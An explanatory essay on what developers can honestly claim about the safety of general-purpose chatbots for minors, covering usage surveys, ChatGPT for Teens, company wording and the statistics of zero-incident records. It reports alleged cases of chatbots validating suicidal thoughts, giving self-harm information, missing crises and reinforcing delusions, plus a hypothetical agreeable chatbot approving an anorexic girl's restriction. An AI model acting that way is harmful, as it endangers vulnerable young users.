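# What developers can honestly claim about the safety of general-purpose chatbots

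## Chatbots, minors and the promises made about them

A general-purpose chatbot is an AI product that converses on almost any subject. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known; others include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Many minors (people under 18) use them, mostly for schoolwork and information but also for company, role-play and advice when they are unhappy. Companies tell parents, schools and regulators that their chatbots are safe for teenagers, and US states are now suing over such claims. The claims are hard to justify because nobody can list in advance what users will type or what a chatbot will reply.

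### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot uses a language model, a program that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Further training, much of it based on people's ratings of sample replies, makes useful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely, but it does not rule out bad replies.

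Because the model draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, the same message can get different replies. If the model gives a 90% probability to a token that opens a cautious answer and 10% to one that opens a careless answer, about one user in ten gets the careless opening, and every later token builds on it. The input can also differ between users who type identical words, because the model receives the whole conversation so far, instructions from the company that the user does not see and, on many accounts, notes saved from earlier chats (the "memory" feature). A question about skipping meals at the start of a new chat is a different input from the same question after forty messages about making weight for a wrestling team.

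The product also changes over time. A company can replace the model, edit the hidden instructions or add a feature overnight without the user installing anything. Settings add more variation. According to OpenAI's help page for families, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, saved memories are on by default for linked teen accounts where the feature is available, and a changed setting may apply only to new conversations. A teenager can therefore have two chats open under different settings.

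A general-purpose chatbot can't be tested the way a child's car seat can, because its possible conversations are too many to list or to test in advance. A car seat has one job, holding a child of a stated size during a crash. Engineers can list the ways it might fail (the buckle opens, the shell cracks, a parent threads the belt wrongly) and crash-test it with a dummy, and the customer buys the same design they tested. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) studied what American children typed into AI apps and found that a typical message had about seven words and a typical day on one app had six messages. As a rough illustration, a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000⁷, or 10²¹, strings of seven words, and 10¹²⁶ sequences of six such strings. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list, and each sequence can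 draw many different replies.

### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

Device records show which apps children use without relying on what they remember or admit. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices. The data covered 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. About a third (31.9%) had used a generative AI app, including 50.4% of those aged 15 to 17 and 20.5% of those aged 10 to 12. ChatGPT was the most common, used by 78.8% of these users. The median user spent 0.18 minutes a day, or about eleven seconds, on generative AI apps, while the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours. An average across all minors therefore hides the few who use chatbots most. The sample includes only families who chose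 a monitoring app, so it may not represent the country.

Surveys give higher figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots. They had used them to search for information (57%), for schoolwork (54%) and for fun (47%); 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The newest figures come from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that 77% of the teens and nearly half of the children aged 9 to 12 had used AI in their free time. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents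 in Bradford, England* (Yap, Orben and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.5% of 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 used generative AI at least once or twice a year and 25.5% used it daily, most commonly for schoolwork.

Estimates of how many minors use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. Pew's figure is 12%, but NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a much higher one from a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The surveys were a year apart, but their wording probably explains much of the gap. A 15-year-old whom NPR interviewed had kept asking ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades. He fits JED's description well enough, but might not think to report this to Pew as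 "emotional support". In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest that other published figures may differ because they use different definitions.

Records of what minors type give a messier picture than their own reports. In their keystroke study, Maheux and colleagues sorted 42,355 "user-app-days", each covering everything one child typed into one app on one day. The children used AI as a tool on 62% of these days. Violence appeared on 15% and sexual role-play also on 15%, with some overlap, and both were relatively more common among younger users. The study included apps built for companionship and role-play, where such content was concentrated, though ChatGPT appeared under every theme. Because it counted days rather than children, heavy users count for more. The researchers could see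 only the children's side of the conversation, so they could not tell whether a chatbot played along or refused.

### The kinds of harm at issue

Harm here means damage to a person. A hazard is a kind of chatbot behaviour that can lead to harm, though a single bad reply may harm nobody. The argument about minors is mainly about five hazards.

The most obvious risk to minors is dangerous advice, meaning instructions or encouragement for self-harm, drug use, extreme dieting or a risky online challenge. The best-known case is Adam Raine's. He died by suicide at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) recounts the parents' allegations that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information related to self-harm.

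A chatbot can also miss a crisis and continue the conversation when the user needs help from a person. Many users are already at risk. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2023 government survey in which one in five US high school students had considered attempting suicide. Saha and colleagues' review of 100 studies of young people and AI cites an evaluation in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated adolescent crises and referred the user to support in only 10%. Because the evaluation tested products designed for companionship, its results cannot be applied to ChatGPT or Gemini.

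The keystroke data show that it is often the minor who requests sexual content, including role-play. In those cases, a safeguard has to work even though the user wants to get past it.

Emotional dependence means that a young person relies on the chatbot in place of other people. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among the young. The remaining hazard is the reinforcement of delusions, where a chatbot agrees with a false belief and helps to elaborate it. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* mentions lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to psychosis and suicide. Dependence and delusion tend to build up over many messages, each of which may look kind or harmless, so an inspector who reads single replies can easily miss them.

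Little is known about how often any of this harms minors. In the JED survey, students who turned to AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health, but the foundation's head of research told NPR that the data cannot show which came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the field, finds mostly one-time surveys, case reports and self-reported data, which also cannot establish cause.

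### ChatGPT for Teens

Companies have responded with versions of their products for younger users. OpenAI announced one of the most elaborate, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. Torney and Radesky explain in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that it is a mode of the ordinary product, not a separate app. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the mode switches on when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or when OpenAI's system estimates that the user is under 18.

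OpenAI calls that estimate age prediction. In *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, another help page, OpenAI says the signals include the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. It acknowledges that the method "is not perfect", and an account can move into or out of the teen mode as the prediction changes. An adult mistaken for a teenager can leave the teen mode by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets the adult product and has little reason to complain, so that mistake is harder to correct. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney, who runs AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said that OpenAI had published no error rates for the system. He and Radesky also want to know how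 well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in.

In this mode, replies are subject to stricter rules from the under-18 part of the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a minor, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also tells the model to take extra care with self-harm, sexualised role-play, dangerous activities and substances, disordered eating, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. These rules are aims, and how often replies meet them depends on the model's training and on chance. Torney and Radesky note that teenagers can make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic, which could deepen the attachment that the rules are meant to prevent. The mode also adds break reminders and steers homework requests towards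 step-by-step help.

OpenAI gives parents controls only if they link their account to their teenager's. A linked parent can block ChatGPT during set hours, switch off features such as voice or image generation, and in some cases turn off one of the filters on sensitive content. The parent cannot read the conversations. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does.

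Parents also receive alerts, but only if they have linked accounts with their child. Software flags a conversation, and trained reviewers then judge whether it shows a serious risk of self-harm or signs of disordered eating. OpenAI also notifies parents if it permanently closes the child's account over conversations about violence. OpenAI told Engadget that it aims to notify parents within an hour of the message. The company warns on its help page that alerts may not identify every concern.

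The mode rolled out worldwide on free and paid personal plans, with full availability in Australia due in September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). On 7 October, seven weeks after the launch, MacRumors reported that ChatGPT had a new model, GPT-6. Any measurements made in August were therefore of an earlier version of the product.

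### Who relies on the promises

Parents use safety claims to decide whether and at what age a child may use a chatbot, and how closely to supervise. Some parents never make that decision. In the Pew survey, about half of parents said their teen used chatbots, while 64% of teens said they did. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use oversight tools. If he is right, a promise that depends on linked accounts and alerts covers only a minority of children, and the default settings have to protect the rest.

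Schools decide whether to allow a chatbot on their devices and whether to recommend it for homework. Regulators and state attorneys general decide whether to investigate or sue a company, and legislators decide whether to write new rules. The people who rely on safety claims do not all need the same information. A regulator needs to know the rate of harm across millions of users, but a low average rate may be of little use to the parent of a girl recovering from anorexia, who needs to know how the chatbot will reply to that girl.

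A company can offer four kinds of evidence for its claim. It can report that it knows of no incidents, meaning cases in which its chatbot seems to have contributed to harm or near harm to a minor. It can publish safety test results, which give the share of replies that broke a stated rule in a prepared set of conversations. It can publish statistics on harm among its users, such as how many show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Or it can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable for a given use in a given setting.

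## What it means to call a chatbot safe for a group of people

Whether any of this evidence is enough depends on what the company has claimed, and "safe" has both a technical and an everyday meaning. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft product standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a particular context, given their society's current values. An engineer can therefore call a ladder safe while expecting that a few people will fall off it. *Safety aspects* says the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which it calls a misunderstanding. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in July 2025, so these definitions are still current.

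### The parts of a complete claim

To check a safety claim, one has to know which hazards, people, product version, settings and kinds of use it covers, as well as the level of risk, what that risk is compared with, and the time period. "Safe for teens" specifies only an age group. Here is an invented claim that specifies everything: "Among 13- to 17-year-olds who use the October 2026 version in teen mode, with memory off, for schoolwork and ordinary conversation, fewer than 1 in 100,000 a year will seriously injure themselves because of the chatbot's replies, which is fewer than among similar teenagers who use a search engine."

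A chatbot can protect a group of people from one hazard but not from another. It may be good at refusing sexual role-play but bad at noticing when a user is in crisis. Reducing one hazard can also make another worse, and ISO/IEC tell people who draft standards to watch for this trade-off. For example, a chatbot that ends every conversation that touches on suicide gives no dangerous advice, but it may also cut off a frightened 14-year-old who has told nobody else.

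Even "teenagers" is a vague group. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* criticises Google's chatbot for treating all teenagers alike "despite huge developmental differences". Teenagers also differ in health. ISO/IEC define a "vulnerable consumer" as someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. Their procedure is to identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and then estimate the risk to each affected group. Developers who make a claim about teenagers should also state whether it covers those the product mistakes for adults.

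A claim about one version and one set of settings does not apply to others, so developers need new evidence when the model changes, as ChatGPT's did in October 2026.

ISO/IEC consider both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could easily have predicted. Developers can easily predict that teenagers will lie about their age, test limits and talk to chatbots late at night, so they cannot dismiss such use as the teenager's fault. Common Sense Media found that Gemini responded appropriately to obviously concerning prompts but quickly failed in longer conversations and with subtler requests. A safety claim about that chatbot could therefore be true for short homework questions but false for long evening conversations.

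"Low risk" means little without the probability and severity of the harm, since a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is very different from the same chance of a miserable evening. Safety claims just as often omit what the chatbot is being compared with. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a leaflet on the company's safeguards, states the goal of "a safer experience for every user, by default", but doesn't specify safer than what. The comparison could be with an earlier ChatGPT, a rival's chatbot or no chatbot.

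The risk to a user depends heavily on the period measured. Suppose that one message in a million leads to serious harm, and that a teenager sends six messages a day. Over a year, or 2,190 messages, the risk of serious harm is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)²¹⁹⁰, or about 1 in 460. Over the five years from 13 to 17 it is about 1 in 92, yet a company could still truthfully advertise the risk as "one in a million". These figures assume that every message carries the same independent risk, which is unrealistic, but they show the scale.

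### Five things "safe" can mean

People who call a chatbot safe may be making any of five claims, and the truth of each depends on different facts.

| Reading | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| No harm will occur | The chatbot never contributes to harm to anyone in the group | It contributes to a single case |
| The risk is acceptable | The probability and severity of harm stay within what society tolerates for that group and use | They exceed it, even if the product is the best on the market |
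| It is safer than the alternative | The same people would come to more harm with a named alternative, such as a search engine, a forum or no chatbot | They would come to as much harm or less |
| It meets a stated rule or test | The product passes, under the conditions that the rule or test lays down | It fails under those conditions |
| It has safeguards | The named features exist and work at least some of the time | They are missing or do nothing |

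If "safe" means that a chatbot harms no one, then almost certainly no chatbot with millions of young users is safe, and no amount of evidence could establish in advance that one was. The meaning that matters most to a parent or regulator is that the risk is acceptable. This is also the hardest to settle, because it requires both an estimate of the risk and a judgement about how much risk to accept. Two people can agree that a product seriously harms one teenager in 50,000 a year and still disagree about whether it is safe.

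The remaining readings appeal to companies because they are easier to support, but none of them implies that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a forum seriously harms 2% of its teenage users each year, and a chatbot would seriously harm 1% of the same teenagers. The chatbot is safer than the forum. It also breaks no rules in a test of 1,000 prepared messages, because the test uses single messages and the harm comes from long conversations. It has a content filter and sends alerts to parents. All three claims are true, but the chatbot still seriously harms 1% of these teenagers each year, which hardly anyone would accept.

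Common Sense Media rated both the under-13 and teen versions of Gemini "High Risk" in *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025). The organisation accepted that the filters offered some protection, but gave the rating because the chatbot still exposed children to some inappropriate material and failed to recognise serious mental health symptoms.

### What companies have said

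Companies seldom say which meaning of "safe" they intend. How parents interpret their claims is partly guesswork, but ISO/IEC's remark about the public suggests that most parents will read more into them than their literal meaning.

OpenAI used the phrase "Built with safety in mind" on a page for parents. Literally, the phrase says only that someone considered safety during design, which could be true of a product with poor safeguards. A parent would more likely infer that the risk to their child is acceptable. Florida's complaint against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, opens with a screenshot of the phrase followed by "Not so," according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. The state argues largely from alleged harms, including Adam Raine's death. In a statement to NPR, OpenAI responded by listing safeguards such as age prediction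 and tools for parents. Neither side rebuts the other, because a chatbot can have every safeguard on OpenAI's list and still carry an unacceptable risk.

In the same complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) cites a LinkedIn post by OpenAI whose web address contains the words "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Because of the word "helps", the claim could be literally true even if teenagers who use ChatGPT were still at risk. "By default" adds that nobody has to switch the protection on. A parent would infer that a teenager who opens ChatGPT and changes nothing is safe, and the Attorney General reads the phrase in a similar way, as an assurance "that the platform is safe for teenage use". But the default a teenager gets depends on whether OpenAI recognises that they are a teenager.

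When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens that August, it promised "stronger built-in safety protections". This claim is about safeguards, and it does not say what they are stronger than. OpenAI may have meant the protections in the adult product or its earlier protections for teenagers, and in either case the new ones could still be weak. A parent would probably infer that the new mode had reduced the risk to a level they need not worry about. Later in the announcement, OpenAI describes the safeguards as "designed to reduce exposure" to content that may be harmful. This is more careful, but it does not say by how much. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* says the protections "are not a guarantee".

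On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman cited progress on mental health to explain why ChatGPT would loosen its restrictions for adults. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of caution, which made it less useful to many people who had no mental health problems. "Now that we have been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues", he wrote, the company would be able to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Mitigating a problem means making it less severe by any amount, so the claim would be literally true if the number of users harmed each week had fallen from 1,000 to 900. "In most cases" also leaves an unknown number of cases in which relaxing the restrictions would not be safe.

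A parent would probably infer that OpenAI had solved the problem, and journalists came close to the same conclusion. Keegan's headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*, changed "mitigate" to "fixed", with some sarcasm. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported that OpenAI had "completed work" to help ChatGPT handle mental health issues better. Over the following days, Altman added qualifications. He said OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently" from others (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, 2025), and he promised to put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025). Both assurances depend on OpenAI's ability to tell who is in crisis and who is a teenager.

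Meta has made a far stronger literal claim on its help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, which tells parents that its assistant, Meta AI, "will not engage" with teens on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and romance. A parent would infer that their child cannot have such a conversation with it, and that is what the claim literally means. A single such conversation would make the claim false, and with so many young users, one seems likely. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), written by the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, more cautiously describes Meta's AI characters as "designed to not engage" in age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm. This is a statement about intention, so it would stay true however often the characters failed.

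Meta also tried to use a standard that parents already knew. In October 2025 it announced that the content settings for teenagers on Instagram would be "guided by" PG-13, the American film rating that warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Mosseri and Wang extended the idea to chatbots, saying that Meta's AIs should not give a teenager a response that would feel out of place in an age-appropriate film. This is a claim about following a rule, but a parent who has relied on film ratings for years would infer that somebody independent had checked the content.

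The Motion Picture Association, which owns the PG-13 rating, called Meta's use of it misleading and demanded that Meta dissociate both its teen accounts and its AI tools from the ratings (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'*). According to the association's press release, *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta first changed "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". In March 2026 it agreed to cut its references to PG-13 substantially and to add a disclaimer that the experience "may not be exactly the same". The standard fits chatbots badly because, as the press release explains, a board of parents watches every film from beginning to end before rating it. No board could review a chatbot that way, since it produces its replies only after the teenager has started typing.

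Google's wording is nearly as absolute as Meta's. *The world’s information, safely explored* (2026) describes "persona protections" that "prevent" Gemini from producing relational statements, role-play and explicit claims of sentience for younger users. Read literally, this covers part of one hazard, emotional dependence. A parent might infer that a child will not become attached to Gemini or, from the page's title, that Gemini is safe in general. Common Sense Media found that Gemini clearly told teenagers it was a computer and not a friend, which partly supports the narrow claim. But the same organisation had rated the product "High Risk" five months before Google published the page.

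Sometimes a headline writer makes a stronger claim than the company did. In *Microsoft AI CEO*, Duffy quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman as saying, "I want to make an AI that you trust your kids to use". This is a wish, so nothing about the present product could make it false. CNN's headline read "We're making an AI that you can trust your kids to use", from which a parent would infer that Microsoft's Copilot already deserves that trust or soon will. Suleyman did go further on sexual content, saying that Copilot should not need a separate mode for young users because Microsoft would not offer romantic or erotic content even to adults. That does not address dangerous advice, missed crises or delusions.

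### When the average hides a vulnerable group

If a company published a full claim with a number averaged over all teenagers, that average could improve while some of them became much less safe. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a million teenagers switch from search engines and forums to a new chatbot. One in a hundred of them is vulnerable, for instance because of an eating disorder.

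| Group (invented figures) | Teenagers | Seriously harmed per year, search and forums | Seriously harmed per year, chatbot | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vulnerable | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) | +200 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 990 (0.1%) | 594 (0.06%) | −396 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,190 (0.119%) | 994 (0.0994%) | −196 |

For example, a warm, agreeable chatbot might keep most teenagers away from the worst forums, while its agreeableness harmed a girl with anorexia who wanted approval for eating less. The average risk among teenagers could fall by about 16% even though her risk doubled.

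Such a result is hard to notice in an average. If a share *p* of the group is vulnerable, the average risk is *p* times the risk of the vulnerable plus (1 − *p*) times the risk of everyone else. With *p* at 1%, a rise of two percentage points among the vulnerable is cancelled out in the average if everyone else's risk falls by only 0.02 points. At the same rates, the average would start to rise once slightly under 2% of the teenagers were vulnerable. In the government survey mentioned earlier, one in five American high school students had considered attempting suicide, so a company that assumed 1% were vulnerable could be wrong even about whether the average risk rises or falls.

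Someone who calls the invented chatbot "safe for teens" can point out that it reduces the number of teenagers who come to serious harm by 196 a year. Withdrawing it to protect the 200 would expose 396 others to serious harm, and they are just as real even though nobody will ever know who they are. A family that doesn't know whether its child is vulnerable does better with the chatbot, on the evidence it has. Society accepts similar trade-offs elsewhere, such as letting shops sell peanuts, which can kill a child with an allergy but which most people would call a safe food.

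The defender can also point to what teenagers lose if adults shut them out. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares exclusion until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18. It reports that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That figure doesn't show whether they benefited, though OpenAI also mentions "promising gains" in student performance from its early evaluation of tools such as Study Mode, which takes a student through a problem step by step. A maths teacher quoted in the company's August announcement gives a stronger example: some students have nobody at home who can help with homework. Some teenagers would also get around a ban by giving a false age and using the adult version.

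The best reply is that parents use "safe for teens" to decide about one child, much as they use the age label on a toy, and they take it to cover their child whether or not that child is typical. The chatbot doubles the risk of serious harm for 10,000 of these teenagers, to one in 25 a year, and they get none of the benefit to the other 990,000. That benefit would not settle the matter under ISO/IEC's procedure either, since the procedure requires an estimate for each affected group of users. Peanuts differ in an important way, because a child with a known allergy can avoid them and the packet carries a warning, whereas a teenager in the early stages of an eating disorder may not recognise it, and her parents may not either. The company also isn't limited to selling this chatbot or none, since it could try to make the product less agreeable to users who show signs of illness.

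The defender has the better argument about whether teenagers should have access, at least if nothing safer is available, but the critic is right that the company could not honestly call the chatbot safe for teens. Benefits can justify offering a risky product, and ISO/IEC allow a product's usefulness to count when people decide how much risk to tolerate. But those benefits do not make a 4% yearly risk of serious harm tolerable for a girl who receives few of them. The company could honestly claim that its chatbot lowers the average risk among teenagers compared with search engines and forums, though it would still have missed the goal in OpenAI's leaflet, a safer experience for *every* user.

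## No reported incidents as evidence of safety

A company that knows of nobody harmed by its chatbot may offer that record as evidence that the product is safe. A head teacher might reason the same way after a year in which pupils used a chatbot and nothing seemed to go wrong. The argument has four premises:

1. People have used the chatbot a great deal.
2. If it had harmed anyone, somebody would have noticed and told the company.
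3. The company knows of no such case.
4. In future, people will use the chatbot much as they do now, and it will reply much as it does now.

If all four are true, the risk is probably low. OpenAI can't use the argument for ChatGPT as a whole, because families and states have sued over many alleged incidents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints in two days of October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. OpenAI could still try the argument for something newer, such as ChatGPT for Teens, and a smaller company could try it for everything it sells.

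### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose pupils at one school have had 4,000 conversations with a chatbot, and none contributed to any harm. If 1% of conversations were harmful, 4,000 harmless ones in a row would be practically impossible, so the school can rule that rate out. But if 1 in 10,000 were harmful, there would still be a 67% chance that all 4,000 were harmless.

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They look for the highest rate at which a clean record would still have had a 5% chance of occurring, and call it the 95% upper bound. If each conversation is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is therefore the value of *p* that solves

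(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Surgeons still needed reminding twelve years later, according to Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. He applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest, so a surgeon with a perfect record in the smallest series couldn't rule out that the operation would kill or maim about one patient in eight.

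For the school, the upper bound is 3/4,000, or 0.075%. If teenagers across the country have 50 million conversations with the same chatbot (an assumed figure), a rate at that bound would mean 37,500 harmful ones. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million conversations without a harmful one. A single harmful conversation would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

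The true rate could be far below the upper bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use upper bounds in later decisions out of caution may get worse results, and recommends combining the data with whatever else they know. A school that treated 0.075% as the true rate might ban a chatbot and send its pupils back to forums that are more dangerous than the chatbot. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds compounds the caution, so adding the bounds for five separate hazards would give too high a total.

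These are good objections to using the bound to choose between products. They give less support to a company that wants the public to believe its rate is low, since the rate could be as high as the bound without contradicting the company's record. Other knowledge about chatbots isn't very reassuring either, because their replies are partly random and testers regularly find failures in them.

### Which conversations count

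In the rule of three, *n* must be the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred. A question about the causes of the French Revolution is very unlikely to lead to self-harm, whatever the chatbot replies. If only 1 in 20 of the school's conversations touched on mood, health, sex or drugs, the school has 200 relevant trials, and the upper bound on the rate of harm in those conversations is 3/200, or 1.5%.

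The trials also have to be independent, and conversations with the same user are not. A hundred conversations about chemistry with one pupil provide very little evidence about how the chatbot would respond to a classmate with an eating disorder. Suppose the 4,000 conversations came from 40 pupils who had 100 each. If harm depended entirely on who the user was, the school would effectively have only 40 trials, and the upper bound would be 7.5% of pupils.

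The effective number of trials probably lies between 40 and 4,000. Survey statisticians estimate it roughly as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of conversations, *m* is the number per user, and ρ measures how alike one user's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different users) to 1 (identical). Even if ρ is 0.1, the school's 4,000 conversations count as about 367 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 0.8%. Messages within one conversation are even more strongly correlated, because each reply depends on all the earlier messages. A company that reports a billion harmless messages may therefore have much less evidence of safety than a billion independent trials would provide.

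### What engineers found with aircraft and cars

Engineers ran into the same problem long before chatbots. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software was that reliable by running it and watching. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

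*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so after a billion hours without a failure, the observer should give only even odds that the next billion will also be free of failures. If we count conversations instead of hours, the school's 4,000 clean conversations give a probability of about 1 in 12,500 that the next 50 million will all be clean.

An observer who has good reasons to trust the program can start with more confidence in it. But Littlewood and Strigini show that anyone who needs a million hours of reliable operation, and will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe the program is that reliable before the test begins, so the test adds very little.

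In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in a highly reliable system. An aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One copy would have to run for over a million years to produce a single expected failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would still take 114 years.

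Fixing faults as they appear helps, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that failed 130 times in testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure rose by a factor of less than four, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and the remaining ones can be very rare. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Similarly, if a chatbot developer corrects bad replies as users complain about them, the most common failures will probably disappear early, while unusual ones remain for a long time.

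The same problem arises with driverless cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

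Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is much harder. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, 40 times the distance needed for the upper bound alone. The same fleet would take around 500 years to drive that far. A company that calls its chatbot safer than a search engine is making this kind of comparison, so a clean record isn't enough evidence. It also needs the rate of harm among people who use search engines.

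Chatbots have an advantage over aircraft and cars because they build up exposure quickly. A popular chatbot can have 3 million conversations in a day. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of evidence when very many copies of a product are in use. Their example is the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But a chatbot may harm a teenager without anyone noticing, unlike a dead telephone line, which callers notice at once.

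### Why a model update weakens the record

A record of no reported incidents is evidence only about the version of the chatbot that was in use at the time. Even a repair can make software worse, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse. In their view, the only way to become confident that a repair has introduced no new fault is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing one. When ChatGPT changed models in October 2026, that confidence in its teen mode had to be built up again through use of the new model.

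The company might answer that its earlier models were safe and that the same people built the new one by the same methods. If all *n* earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe models, the sixth would still have a one-in-seven chance of being unsafe. They consider even this estimate optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

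A chatbot's record from before a change is still some evidence of its safety afterwards, particularly if the change was small. A company that only corrects a spelling mistake in the hidden instructions has little reason to discard the record. Replacing the model or adding a feature such as memory weakens that evidence more, because either can alter replies on every subject at once.

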